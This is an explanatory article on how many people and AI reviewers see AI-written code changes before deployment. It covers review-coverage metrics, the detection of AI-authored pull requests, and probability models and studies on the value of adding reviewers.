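# How many reviewers see an AI-written code change before deployment

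## What happens to a code change between writing and deployment

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change goes into live use. Reviewers look for bugs and security holes, check that the next person will be able to understand the code, and learn what their colleagues are changing. Until recently, both the author and the reviewer were nearly always people. AI systems now write most of the new code at some companies and review a growing share of it, so it is no longer clear how many people, if any, have read a given change before it runs.

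Code review began as a formal inspection process, which Michael Fagan devised at IBM in the 1970s. Several developers went through the code line by line, often on paper, in a series of scheduled meetings. Most teams later moved to a much lighter process in which the author submits one small change at a time and a colleague, often the only reviewer, reads it on a screen and approves it.

### A login fix, step by step

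Suppose an online shop locks an account after five wrong passwords in a row. Customers complain that they stay locked out even after resetting their password. A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands) and tells it to clear the count of wrong passwords "when someone resets their password".

The agent finds the right file and adds one line, but the line runs when a customer requests a reset, before anyone has clicked the link in the email. Anybody who knows a customer's email address can request a reset. The change resolves the customers' complaint, but it also lets an attacker guess four passwords, request a reset, and keep repeating this without being locked out.

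The agent edits a separate copy of the code, and the developer who asked for the fix is normally the only person who might watch it work. She can read the edits as they appear and stop the session, or she can leave it running unattended.

When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request on GitHub, the biggest site where developers store code and work on it together. A pull request is a set of proposed edits to a codebase that others review as one unit. It shows the old lines and the new ones, with a description that the agent has usually written too. Everyone with access to the project can now see the fix, and on an open-source project that means everyone on the internet. The project's maintainers can reject the fix by closing the pull request, but nobody has to look at it yet. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents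 started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures include pull requests that were never accepted.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, a service that builds the program with the change and runs a fixed set of checks. Some of these are tests, which run the program and compare the result with one that somebody wrote down in advance. The agent has probably added a test for its own fix that enters five wrong passwords, resets the password through the emailed link, and logs in. This test passes because the count does go back to zero, but it does so too early. To catch the fault, somebody would have had to think of a test in which an attacker requests a reset and never completes it.

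Other checks are rule-based scanners, which typically don't run the program. A scanner compares the code with a list of known bad patterns, such as a password written to a log file or a database query built by inserting user input directly into its text. The misplaced line is ordinary code and matches nothing on the list. Either kind of check can stop the change if the organisation requires a pass; otherwise, a failure is only reported.

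A reviewer reads the change and judges whether it does the right thing, including in situations for which nobody wrote a test or a rule. An AI reviewer is a language-model system that does this job and then comments on the change, approves it or blocks it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An AI reviewer might well spot that the count goes to zero too soon. If the system is set up only to comment, the developer can ignore it, but if it can block the change, she has to deal with the comment or find someone with the power to override the block.

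A person then opens the pull request and can comment, ask for changes or approve the merge. Approving can take as little as one click, and the platform records the reviewer's name and the time. For sensitive parts of a codebase, the organisation can name a code owner, a person or team who must approve any change. If the security team owns this shop's login code, for example, the fix can't be merged without that team's approval, however many other people approve it. Some organisations let low-risk changes skip human review, though a login check is a poor candidate for that.

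Merging adds the change to the shared codebase. Someone with permission merges it, or software does so automatically once the required checks and approvals are complete. Every colleague who then fetches the latest code gets the change. Any of them may notice a fault in it and undo the change, but nobody has asked them to look for one.

Deployment puts the merged code into live use, within minutes at some companies and in scheduled releases at others. The engineers who run the service can hold a release or roll it back to the earlier version. Companies sometimes treat the number of rollbacks as a rough sign of code quality. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited a one-third drop in rollbacks as a sign that people are writing better code with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. But a rollback happens only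 when somebody notices a problem. Engineers see a crash almost at once, while a weakened security check appears to work until an attacker tries it.

### Who the author is

The story so far has skipped over something. Can the person who approves the login fix be the developer who asked for it?

Normally, at least one reviewer must be someone other than the author. This rule was easy to apply when people typed their own code. When an agent writes the code at a developer's request, whether the developer's approval satisfies the rule depends on which of them counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the same approval counts as a second look. If the developer is the author and the agent is her tool, she has checked her own work and nobody else has reviewed it.

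She didn't write the line, so she can look with fresh eyes for slips the agent made in writing it, such as a deleted check or the wrong variable. But the login fault comes from the wording of her own request. "When someone resets their password" can mean when they ask for the reset or when they finish it. She meant the second, never noticed the first, and will read the agent's work with her own meaning in mind. A colleague who never saw the request has to work out from the code when the count goes to zero, so he is more likely to wonder whether that is the right moment. Her approval therefore adds a second person's check of the code, but not of the idea behind it.

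Many organisations also require a second person to approve changes so that no single employee, or thief with one employee's password, can deploy code alone. This works only if the person who prompted the agent counts as the author. Otherwise, that person could ask the agent for a back door and then approve it.

Review platforms apply their rules to accounts, which doesn't settle whether a developer counts as an independent reviewer of a change her agent wrote. GitHub does not let the account that opened a pull request approve it, so the developer can't approve the change if the agent works through her account. If the agent has its own account, she appears to be an independent reviewer and can approve the change unless another rule prevents it.

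The case for calling the person who directs the agent a reviewer gets stronger as the agent does more on its own. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains that this means Claude takes a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result, while a human mainly reviews and approves. That person has written next to nothing and may be the only human who sees the work. Counting her as the author instead of a reviewer could therefore reduce the share of the resulting code changes that have had human review from all of them to possibly none.

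The safer convention is to count the person who prompted the agent as the author, and to count a human review only when somebody else did it. This is a little unfair to developers who check their agents' work carefully. But if the prompter's own reading counted as a review, a company could report full human review even if no second person ever read a change, which seems the worse error. Some agents pick up bug reports from a queue without a prompt. The first person to read a change from one of these agents is a reviewer under either convention, but may know little about its purpose.

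### How much of the code AI writes

AI is now involved in writing most new code at the largest AI companies, according to the companies' own figures, and there is little other evidence.

Anthropic has published the most carefully defined figure for the share of code written by AI. As of May 2026, it attributed more than 80% of the lines it merged to production to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because its attribution method has gaps and some of the remaining lines were auto-generated rather than written by hand. Its leaders' looser estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code.

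A newer but vaguer figure comes from the company's filing for a stock-market listing: Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or make clear how much of the code goes live without people changing it. The company also warns in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore reflect real growth, a change in what the company counts, or both.

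On 22 April 2026, Pichai said that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Unlike the other figures, this one includes a claim about review, because it covers code that AI generated and engineers approved. It would be useful to know whether the engineer who approved the code was usually the one who had prompted the AI. By October, Pichai was calling the number "meaningless" because, he said, AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches.

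The only evidence for OpenAI is a remark by its president, Greg Brockman, who said at a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* gives two possible readings. AI may write 80% of the lines added to the codebase, or it may play some part, perhaps no more than autocomplete, in 80% of the coding work. Brockman added that it was "hard to know what percent is not" AI-written, which fits the second reading better.

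Agents can write a high share of code and still need people to correct them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These rates are compatible with Brockman's 80% if people keep correcting the agent or asking again, and the corrected code may still count as AI-written.

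All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have little reason to understate these percentages. Figures from outside the labs are less clear. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes. The respondents were estimating their own AI use, and "significantly assisted" is a broad category.

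The percentages also use different units, since Anthropic's 80% counts lines and GitHub's 40% counts pull requests. A pull request that adds a 2,000-line generated file counts 2,000 times as much as the one-line login fix in Anthropic's figure, and the same in GitHub's. Reviewers approve whole changes, so a share of lines is a poor guide to how many of the changes in their queue come from an agent.

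In the three months to 30 September 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, Business Standard reports, citing the filing. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the figure does not imply a 45-fold gain in useful work. It is a better guide to how much code there is to read. Anthropic had already said, when the increase was smaller, that human code review had become a bottleneck.

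### Seeing, examining and finding

None of these figures shows whether anyone read the code. Finding out for the login fix means answering three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The whole team and the AI reviewer could see the change as soon as the pull request opened. Anyone can confirm this from the project's access settings.

The record might show that a member of the security team approved the fix at 4:50 p.m. on a Friday, but that proves only that he clicked a button. A written comment about the new line would be better evidence that he had read it.

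Whether the examination would have found the fault depends on whether he stopped at the line and asked himself who can request a reset. Nobody can determine this from the record of one approval, however complete it is. Estimating his chances would require giving similar reviewers many changes with known faults and counting how many of the faults they report.

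## How review coverage is defined and counted

Review coverage is the share of changes that somebody reviewed. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) used this definition to study large open-source projects before AI reviewers existed. A company that uses AI reviewers needs separate figures for human and AI review. It also has to decide what counts as a review and which changes to include in the total, and these decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points.

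### One week of changes

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a week. Before the merge, 560 of them had one human reviewer other than the author, 120 had two, and 320 had none. AI reviewers examined 840 changes, and a person also reviewed 600 of those. Human reviewers wrote at least one comment on 210 changes and approved another 470 without comment. They wrote 340 comments, each on a particular line. Changes without a human reviewer averaged 200 lines, and the others averaged 50.

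The company also sorts changes into two risk tiers, which determine the reviews a change needs. People reviewed 95 of the 100 high-risk changes, which are changes to login and payment code, and 585 of the 900 others. In the risk-weighted figure, each high-risk change counts as ten.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Human coverage | merged changes with at least one human reviewer ÷ all merged changes | 680 ÷ 1,000 = 68% |
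| Coverage by at least *k* people | merged changes with *k* or more human reviewers ÷ all merged changes | for *k* = 2, 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12% |
| Mean human reviewers per change | total of the human reviewers on each change ÷ all merged changes | (560 × 1 + 120 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.8 |
| Automated coverage | merged changes that an AI reviewer examined ÷ all merged changes | 840 ÷ 1,000 = 84% |
| Coverage by either | (changes with a human reviewer + changes with an AI reviewer − changes with both) ÷ all merged changes | (680 + 840 − 600) ÷ 1,000 = 92% |
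| Substantive share | merged changes with a written human comment ÷ all merged changes | 210 ÷ 1,000 = 21% |
| Human coverage by lines | lines in changes with a human reviewer ÷ lines in all merged changes | 34,000 ÷ 98,000 = 35% |
| Human coverage by risk | total weight of changes with a human reviewer ÷ total weight of all merged changes | (95 × 10 + 585) ÷ (100 × 10 + 900) = 81% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | human comments ÷ thousands of lines in changes with a human reviewer | 340 ÷ 34 = 10 |

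The week is invented, but its 68% and 84% are the rates that He, Agarwal and colleagues found at a mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Those two rates alone aren't enough to calculate how many changes nobody saw. If AI reviewers had examined all 680 changes that people reviewed, 160 changes would have had no reviewer of either kind. If they had examined only 520 of those 680, the smallest possible overlap, every change would have had a reviewer. In this example, 80 changes had no reviewer, and the company can work that out only if it records the overlap.

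The mean of 0.8 human reviewers per change is the share of changes with at least one plus the share with at least two (0.68 + 0.12). It would also be 0.8 if 400 changes had two reviewers and the other 600 had none, so it's a poor substitute for the coverage figures.

Weighting human coverage by lines roughly halves the figure, because the changes without a human reviewer were four times as long. Weighting by lines is older than coding agents. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research by Thompson and Wagner, who measured both unreviewed pull requests and unreviewed churn (the lines that developers add or remove without a review). Large generated files can distort the line-weighted figure, as they distort the share of code that AI writes.

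Weighting by risk raises coverage to 81%, but the company chooses the weights. If each high-risk change counted 100 times as much as an ordinary one, coverage for the same week would be 93%. Publishing separate figures for each tier would be more informative. Coverage is 95% for high-risk changes and 65% for the rest.

The comment rate uses the formula from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The formula counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one pull request, so that a long argument doesn't dominate the average, and at most 20,000 lines per pull request. It excludes unreviewed changes, so the rate could rise even as coverage fell if reviewers gave up on the biggest changes. Dividing by all 98,000 merged lines gives 3.5 comments per thousand lines instead of 10.

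### What counts as a human review

Depending on what the analyst accepts as a human review, human coverage for this one week can be anything from 21% to 92%.

The low figure comes from leaving out silent approvals. Counting a silent approval as a review, as He and colleagues do, gives 68%. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) treat every pull request without comments as unreviewed, which gives 21%. They concede that a maintainer may inspect a change and leave no comment, but say they have no empirical way to distinguish these cases from changes nobody reviewed. Neither rule separates people who approved without reading from people who read carefully and had nothing to add, so the first overcounts reviews and the second undercounts them.

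The high figure comes from counting AI reviewers as people, an easy mistake when they post from ordinary user accounts. At the company He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of the recorded reviews, and review bots alone wrote about half of the comments. Duma and colleagues found automated reviewers among GitHub accounts of the type "User" and removed more than 1,100 comments that had been attributed to people in their data.

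Analysts usually filter out bots by account name first. Bodkin and colleagues exclude names with endings such as "-bot" and "-ci", including the hyphen so that they don't exclude a reviewer named Talbot. They also look at behaviour, since an account that posts nearly the same text on many changes is probably a program, and they settle borderline cases by hand. Neither the name check nor the behaviour check catches a person who pastes an AI system's comments into a review under her own name.

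Some comments that people write aren't reviews. In repositories where both agents and people had opened pull requests, Duma and colleagues classified 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who gives such an order may have read the code closely or may only have noticed a failed test. Even the comments classed as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Under the usual definition, either comment would make an otherwise silent approval count as a substantive review.

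Human coverage also depends on whether the developer who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer. Suppose she was the only human reviewer for 150 of the week's changes. If she counts as the author, which is the safer convention, human coverage falls to 53%. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pull requests in their GitHub data received independent review more often than people's if this developer counted as an independent reviewer, but less often if she didn't. The developer who invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

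An approval also covers only the version the reviewer saw, and an agent may edit the code afterwards, perhaps to fix something an AI reviewer noticed. If this happened to 90 of the changes, a human reviewed the merged code in only 59% of the week's changes. Under this strict count, an approval no longer counts after any later edit, whether a corrected typo or a rewritten function. Ignoring small edits would be fairer to reviewers, but a small edit can still contain a fault, like the single faulty line in the login fix.

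Finally, people may review a change after it has merged. If they review 100 of the unreviewed changes the following week, 78% of the changes will have had a human reviewer at some point. Human coverage as defined here stays at 68%, because the late reviews may find a fault in the shared codebase but couldn't have kept it out. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) associates reviewing before code enters the codebase with efficiency and reviewing afterwards with quality, and concludes that no single strategy is best everywhere. The two kinds of review should be reported separately, but published rates can mix them. For example, Bodkin and colleagues count any human review within eight weeks of the pull request's creation, whether it happens before or after the merge.

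### Which changes belong in the total

Developers with enough permissions can sometimes push edits directly to the shared codebase without opening a pull request, so an analyst who works from a list of pull requests would miss those edits. If the company's developers pushed 250 unreviewed edits this way during the week, human coverage would be 680 out of 1,250, or 54%.

McIntosh and colleagues avoided this by starting from the codebase. They took every commit (a saved set of edits) leading up to a release and searched for the matching review. They found one for 98% of the commits in a release of Qt, a framework for building applications, but for only 39% in the graphics toolkit VTK. The figure for Android was 2%, and they dropped that project from the study. Commits without a match may still have been reviewed somewhere that the records don't link to.

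Merged changes are the right total for measuring how much code goes live without human review. Some studies count all pull requests, including open and rejected ones. Suppose the company has another 300 of these. Coverage of all pull requests is 57% if people reviewed 60 of them and 71% if they reviewed 240. This figure would fall if agents submitted many proposals that nobody had time to open, and rise if reviewers read most proposals and rejected many. Neither would change how much of the merged code people had reviewed.

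Bodkin and colleagues wait eight weeks before they count, so that recent changes have time to be reviewed and merged. In the two quarters they checked, more than 97% of the reviews, comments and merges that had happened by June 2026 fell within those eight weeks.

Review coverage across several repositories also depends on how they are averaged. Pooling all the changes gives the busiest repositories the most influence. Bodkin and colleagues pooled data from open-source AI projects and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with detected AI use than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they instead averaged the repositories' own rates, giving more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. A few busy repositories with low review rates and heavy AI use could produce that pattern even if reviewers elsewhere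 reviewed both kinds of change equally often.

### Finding the AI-written changes

To compare review of AI-written and human-written code, an analyst first has to tell them apart. The company that He and colleagues studied labels pull requests it attributes to AI, but the researchers couldn't observe how it decides. They also had usage logs from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, but these didn't always match the labels. Of 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request labeled as AI. The logs don't cover other tools. They also record each developer's use by month, so they can't be used to identify which code changes came from that use.

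Researchers who study public repositories have to look for traces that the tools leave. Bodkin and colleagues search for commit trailers (lines at the end of a commit's description, such as "Generated with Claude Code"), accounts that belong to coding agents, and branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) with names that begin with a tool's usual prefix. Branch names are the weakest evidence. Among sampled pull requests with no other trace, the researchers confirmed an agent's involvement for 95% of those with the prefix "codex/" but only 42% of those with "claude/". They couldn't settle the remaining "claude/" cases because a developer can type such a name herself.

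These methods detected AI use in about 17% of the pull requests from the second quarter of 2026. This is a minimum, because accepting an AI suggestion in an editor leaves no trace in the repository, and neither does using OpenAI's Codex command-line tool by default. Squash merging, which combines all of a change's commits into one, can also erase the trailers. False positives from doubtful branch names have much less effect, since requiring better evidence for those names lowers the share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

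AI-written changes that analysts fail to detect are counted as human-written, which distorts the comparison. Suppose agents wrote 500 changes, of which people reviewed 60%, and developers wrote another 500, of which people reviewed 80%. If the analyst detects only 200 of the agents' changes, and people reviewed 60% of those too, the other 300 lower the measured coverage of developers' changes to 72.5%. The measured gap is then 12.5 points instead of 20. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence that reviewers treat both kinds of code alike.

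Better disclosure of AI use would help, and many reviewers want it for their own work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents asked for information about a change's origin, purpose or ownership before review, including whether the author had used AI and which parts it had generated. But a developer who expects AI-written code to be treated more strictly has a reason not to disclose it.

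### Measuring attention

Even a perfect count of reviews would not show how long anyone spent reading or what they understood. Records usually include when a reviewer approved a change but not when they began reading it. The interval that He and colleagues measure runs from the first human review to the merge, so it can include breaks, weekends and days of waiting for the author. They have to ignore bots when identifying the first review, because a bot can respond within seconds and hide a long wait for a human reviewer.

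Researchers have therefore also studied participation, meaning how involved reviewers are in a review. McIntosh and colleagues found that coverage helped explain the number of defects after release in only two of the four releases they studied. Their models also associated low participation with up to five extra defects in a component. *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a later study by McIntosh, also links defects to reviewers' expertise in the code they review. These are correlations, but they suggest that a company should look at more than whether someone approved a change.

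Bodkin and colleagues propose five categories of evidence that AI companies could collect about human attention. Four cover work outside the formal review, and most of that evidence would have to come from transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents.

Specification is how concrete a person's instructions are and whether she maintains or revises them as the work goes on. This measure would have been useful for the login fix, where the fault came from an ambiguous request. However, a developer can ask another model to write a detailed specification and paste it in without reading it.

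Interaction depth is how much people question the agent, ask it to clarify its work and change what it does. Staff could easily inflate this measure by asking more questions. Even honest results are hard to interpret, because a long exchange may come from curiosity or confusion, and a simple task done correctly may not need one.

Inspection is how often and for how long people look at the agent's output. It is the closest measure of reading time, but a file can be open on a screen without anyone reading it.

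The documentation measure covers how complete and accurate the written explanation of the code is, and how much people revised it. An agent can now write good documentation for code that no employee understands, so quality alone is weak evidence that anyone understands the code. Human revisions that correct the substance are better evidence, but someone could raise the revision count by rewording a few sentences.

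The remaining category, review, covers how often people review agents' code, how quickly they do it, and how much they comment. Reviewers can game all of these measures by approving everything, waiting an hour before they do so, and splitting one comment into three. Comments per thousand lines can also fall without any drop in attention if agents write longer code or add large generated files. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* runs an AI model first to catch the most common issues, so that people can concentrate on design. A team that does this may well write fewer comments while paying as much attention as before.

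Bodkin et al. have collected only the review figures among the five proxies, and most of the others are untested. They also say that steady figures don't prove good understanding, that changing figures don't prove bad understanding, and that they know of no clear threshold for concern. The proxies are probably most useful when they aren't used to set bonuses. He et al. make the same point about counts of merged pull requests, which stop measuring what they should once they become a target.

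An invented case in Bodkin and colleagues' paper shows how a team can review every change and still misunderstand what its program does. A five-person team has built a program, mostly with coding agents, that tries out different ways of training a model and passes on the best result. All the tests pass, and human coverage is 100% because people have reviewed every pull request. The reviews took a normal amount of time. Auditors pick the team because it is merging three times as much code as before while its review comments per line are falling. One auditor asks what happens when a run stops early. The team lead answers that the program leaves the run out of the ranking, but the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early can beat one that finished. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened.

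## How much each additional reviewer adds

A second reviewer is useful if they report faults that the first one missed. How often this happens depends on how good each reviewer is at finding faults and whether both tend to miss the same ones. Simple probability gives a first estimate of the gain, which can be compared with results from real teams that used more reviewers.

### Reviewers who work independently

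The catch rate, p, is the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty change reports the fault. The probability that he misses it is 1 − p. Suppose k reviewers have the same catch rate and work independently, so that one reviewer's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that they all miss the fault is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the probability that at least one of them catches it is:

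1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reviewer catches half of the faults they see, two reviewers catch 75% and three catch 87.5%. Each new reviewer catches half of the faults the others missed, so the second adds 25 percentage points and the third adds 12.5. Ten reviewers would miss about one fault in a thousand.

The relative gain from a second reviewer also depends on how many faults each reviewer catches. If each catches 90%, the second raises the share found only from 90% to 99%. If each catches 10%, two reviewers find 19% and four find 34%, so doubling the number of reviewers nearly doubles the number of faults they find.

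Only people who examine the change count towards k, so someone who approves it without reading it adds nothing. A reviewer who notices a fault but doesn't report it also adds nothing, because the catch rate includes only reported faults.

### Faults that everyone misses

Colleagues rarely work independently in this sense. Suppose three people review the login fix. Its description says the count of wrong passwords is cleared "when someone resets their password", and all three take this to mean when the customer finishes the reset. If the first reviewer passes the faulty line because of this reading, the other two probably will too.

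A shared blind spot is a class of faults that several reviewers all miss for the same reason, such as a misleading description, an incomplete checklist, or a gap in what everyone on the team knows. Two AI reviewers that run on the same model may also share blind spots, and researchers have measured how far the errors of AI systems overlap.

Suppose 30% of faults are invisible to everyone on the team, and each reviewer still catches 50% of all faults. Each reviewer then catches about 71% of the visible 70% (50 ÷ 70) and misses the other 29%. Two reviewers both miss about 8% of the visible faults (0.29 × 0.29), so together they catch 92% of them, or 64% of all faults. Three reviewers catch 68% of all faults, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 70%.

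Some faults are hard to find, but reviewers can still catch them. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the easier half of faults and 10% of the harder half, which again makes 50% overall. Two reviewers catch 99% of the easy faults but only 19% of the hard ones, or 59% of the total. This is lower than the 64% for two reviewers with a blind spot. But ten reviewers catch 65% of the hard faults and 83% of the total, well above the 70% limit with a blind spot.

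Both cases follow from a general rule. When faults differ in difficulty in the same way for two reviewers, the share of faults the pair catches is lower than the figure for independent reviewers by the variance of the catch rate across faults. In the example with easy and hard faults, the variance is 0.16, so the pair catches 0.75 − 0.16 = 0.59 of the faults.

A team that wants to catch more faults therefore has to know why it is missing them. Another reviewer with the same background may find a fault that is merely hard to spot, but to find one in a shared blind spot, the team needs someone who knows something the others don't or who hasn't read the same misleading description.

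### Relying on the other reviewer

So far, we have assumed that each reviewer is equally careful whether or not anyone else reviews the change. In practice, the first reviewer may skim the login code because he knows the security team will look at it. The security reviewer may then see his approval and assume the change basically works. Without intending to, both may read less carefully than they would have alone.

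If two otherwise independent reviewers each drop from catching 50% of faults to catching 30%, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, which is one percentage point more than a single careful reviewer who catches 50%. If their individual catch rates drop below about 29%, the pair catches fewer faults than that single reviewer.

The table shows how these assumptions affect the share of faults that reviewers catch. One reviewer alone catches 50% in every row.

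| Assumption | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are independent | 75% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 30% of faults are invisible to everyone | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Half of the faults are easy and half are hard | 59% | 63.5% | 83% |
| Each catch rate drops to 30% when others also review | 51% | 66% | 97% |
| 30% of faults are invisible, and each catch rate drops to 30% | 47% | 57% | 70% |

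In this example, reviewers' reliance on each other removes almost all the benefit of adding a second reviewer, while the blind spot removes less than half of it. When both problems occur together, two reviewers catch fewer faults than one would have caught alone.

The blind spot matters more in larger groups. With four or more reviewers, it causes more missed faults than reliance does, because enough reviewers together will find most visible faults even if each one is careless. The 97% for ten reviewers is probably too high, though, since people are likely to rely on each other more in a group of ten than in a pair. If each person's catch rate fell to 5%, all ten together would catch only 40%.

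These rates are invented, and milder reliance would change the ranking. A drop from 50% to 45%, for example, would still let two reviewers catch 70%. But the example shows that a company can't tell how much a second approval adds from the number of approvals alone.

Reliance is also easier to reduce than a blind spot. A team can ask reviewers to write down their findings before they see anyone else's, although they will then report some faults twice. It can also give each reviewer a different job, such as checking the database code or looking for ways to attack the login. Skipping part of the change does less harm if a colleague has agreed to read that part.

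### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

In the best-known experiment on the number of reviewers, Porter, Siy and colleagues studied a team building a compiler at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, between June 1994 and December 1995 (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, 1997). The finished system contained more than 55,000 new lines of code, which developers inspected in units of about 300 lines.

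For each unit, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers besides the author. They drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, so the best reviewers were unlikely to all end up on the same kind of team. Each reviewer read the code alone and noted possible faults. The reviewers and the author then went through the code in a meeting, where they could drop false alarms and find new faults. In some of the 88 inspections, a second team inspected the same code separately.

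Two reviewers found more faults per thousand lines than one. Four reviewers found no more than two reviewers did, and they took more hours of work. Porter and colleagues suggest that a company could cut its teams from four reviewers to two and save effort without losing effectiveness.

The first of these results is less certain than it looks, because only seven inspections used a single reviewer in a single session. The researchers had agreed to stop any arrangement that put the product at risk, and they soon dropped this one. They also used a fairly loose significance test, which accepts a 10% risk of a false positive. Their abstract concludes that the arrangements they tried had no significant effect on how well inspections found faults.

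The second result is hard to reconcile with the formula. If two independent reviewers each caught half of the faults, a third of the faults they found would be found by both. At Lucent, the median overlap before the meeting was zero for teams of two and teams of four. That suggests each reviewer had a low catch rate and found a few faults that the others missed. But adding reviewers should help most when catch rates are low. With independent catch rates of 10%, four reviewers would find almost twice as many faults as two.

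Reliance doesn't seem to explain the missing gain, at least during the reading. Reviewers in teams of four found as many faults each as reviewers in teams of two. In the meetings, however, the bigger teams threw out more of the reported issues. Some of these may have been real faults. If so, the extra reviewers did find more faults, but the group rejected them.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. When two pairs of reviewers inspected the same code and held separate, small meetings, they found almost entirely different faults, but their combined total was no higher than a single pair usually found. Differences between pieces of code may have hidden the gain. The researchers didn't know how many faults each unit contained, so they couldn't calculate the share that a team had caught, and a team could look good because its code had more faults to find.

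The number of reviewers and sessions had left much of the variation unexplained, so Porter, Siy and colleagues looked for other explanations in a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997). They found that who reviewed the code, and which code they reviewed, mattered much more than how the company had arranged the inspection. Finding a better second reviewer is therefore probably more useful than adding a third.

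The experiment's conditions favoured large teams more than a modern pull request does, because Lucent's reviewers had to prepare on their own before they met. On GitHub, the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's comments and approval, and so has more opportunity to rely on them.

Many teams settled on two reviewers after they gave up formal meetings. Between 2008 and 2013, the median review had two participants besides the author at the chip maker AMD, on Microsoft's Bing, Office and SQL Server teams, and on Google's Android and Chrome OS projects. These medians leave out changes that nobody reviewed, so they don't show what share of changes were reviewed. At Microsoft, authors typically invited three or four people, and about two took part. Reviews with more active participants had only slightly more comments and no more revised versions than reviews with fewer.

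This is only indirect evidence that the third and fourth reviewers add little. A comment doesn't necessarily identify a fault, and a later reviewer may have nothing to write because the author has already fixed the problem. Teams may also have settled on two reviewers because they lacked the resources for more.

### Defects after release

If review removes faults, well-reviewed code should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues tested this in the projects Qt, VTK and ITK (a toolkit for analysing images). They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component (a folder of code) during the six months after a release. This mainly tests the value of having any review, not of adding reviewers.

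Their counts make it possible to compare components in which every change had a review with all the others.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect | Other components with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

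McIntosh and colleagues found that full review was associated with far fewer defects in Qt 5.1 and slightly fewer in Qt 5.0. In ITK, fully reviewed components were more likely to have a defect, though the numbers are small. In this direct comparison, the benefit was statistically significant only for Qt 5.1.

They then built statistical models that allow for other causes of defects, such as a component's size and its earlier defects. In these models, coverage mattered only in Qt 5.0 and VTK, and not in Qt 5.1, the one release where the direct comparison had found a benefit. Because the releases that show an effect change with the method, these results aren't a firm basis for policy.

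In all three releases with enough data to test, fully reviewed components had more defects when more of their changes went undiscussed. In Qt 5.0, components also had more defects when authors had often approved their own changes and no one else had. Hasty reviews, which the researchers defined as faster than 200 lines an hour, were linked to defect counts in Qt 5.1.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reran the analysis with the original Qt data and couldn't confirm that review measures help to predict defects. Review measures are strongly related to each other and to other features of the code, so an analyst has to leave some out of the model. The apparent effect of review depended on which ones were left out, and it varied between releases. Removing every review measure reduced the share of the variation in defects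 that the model explained from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1.

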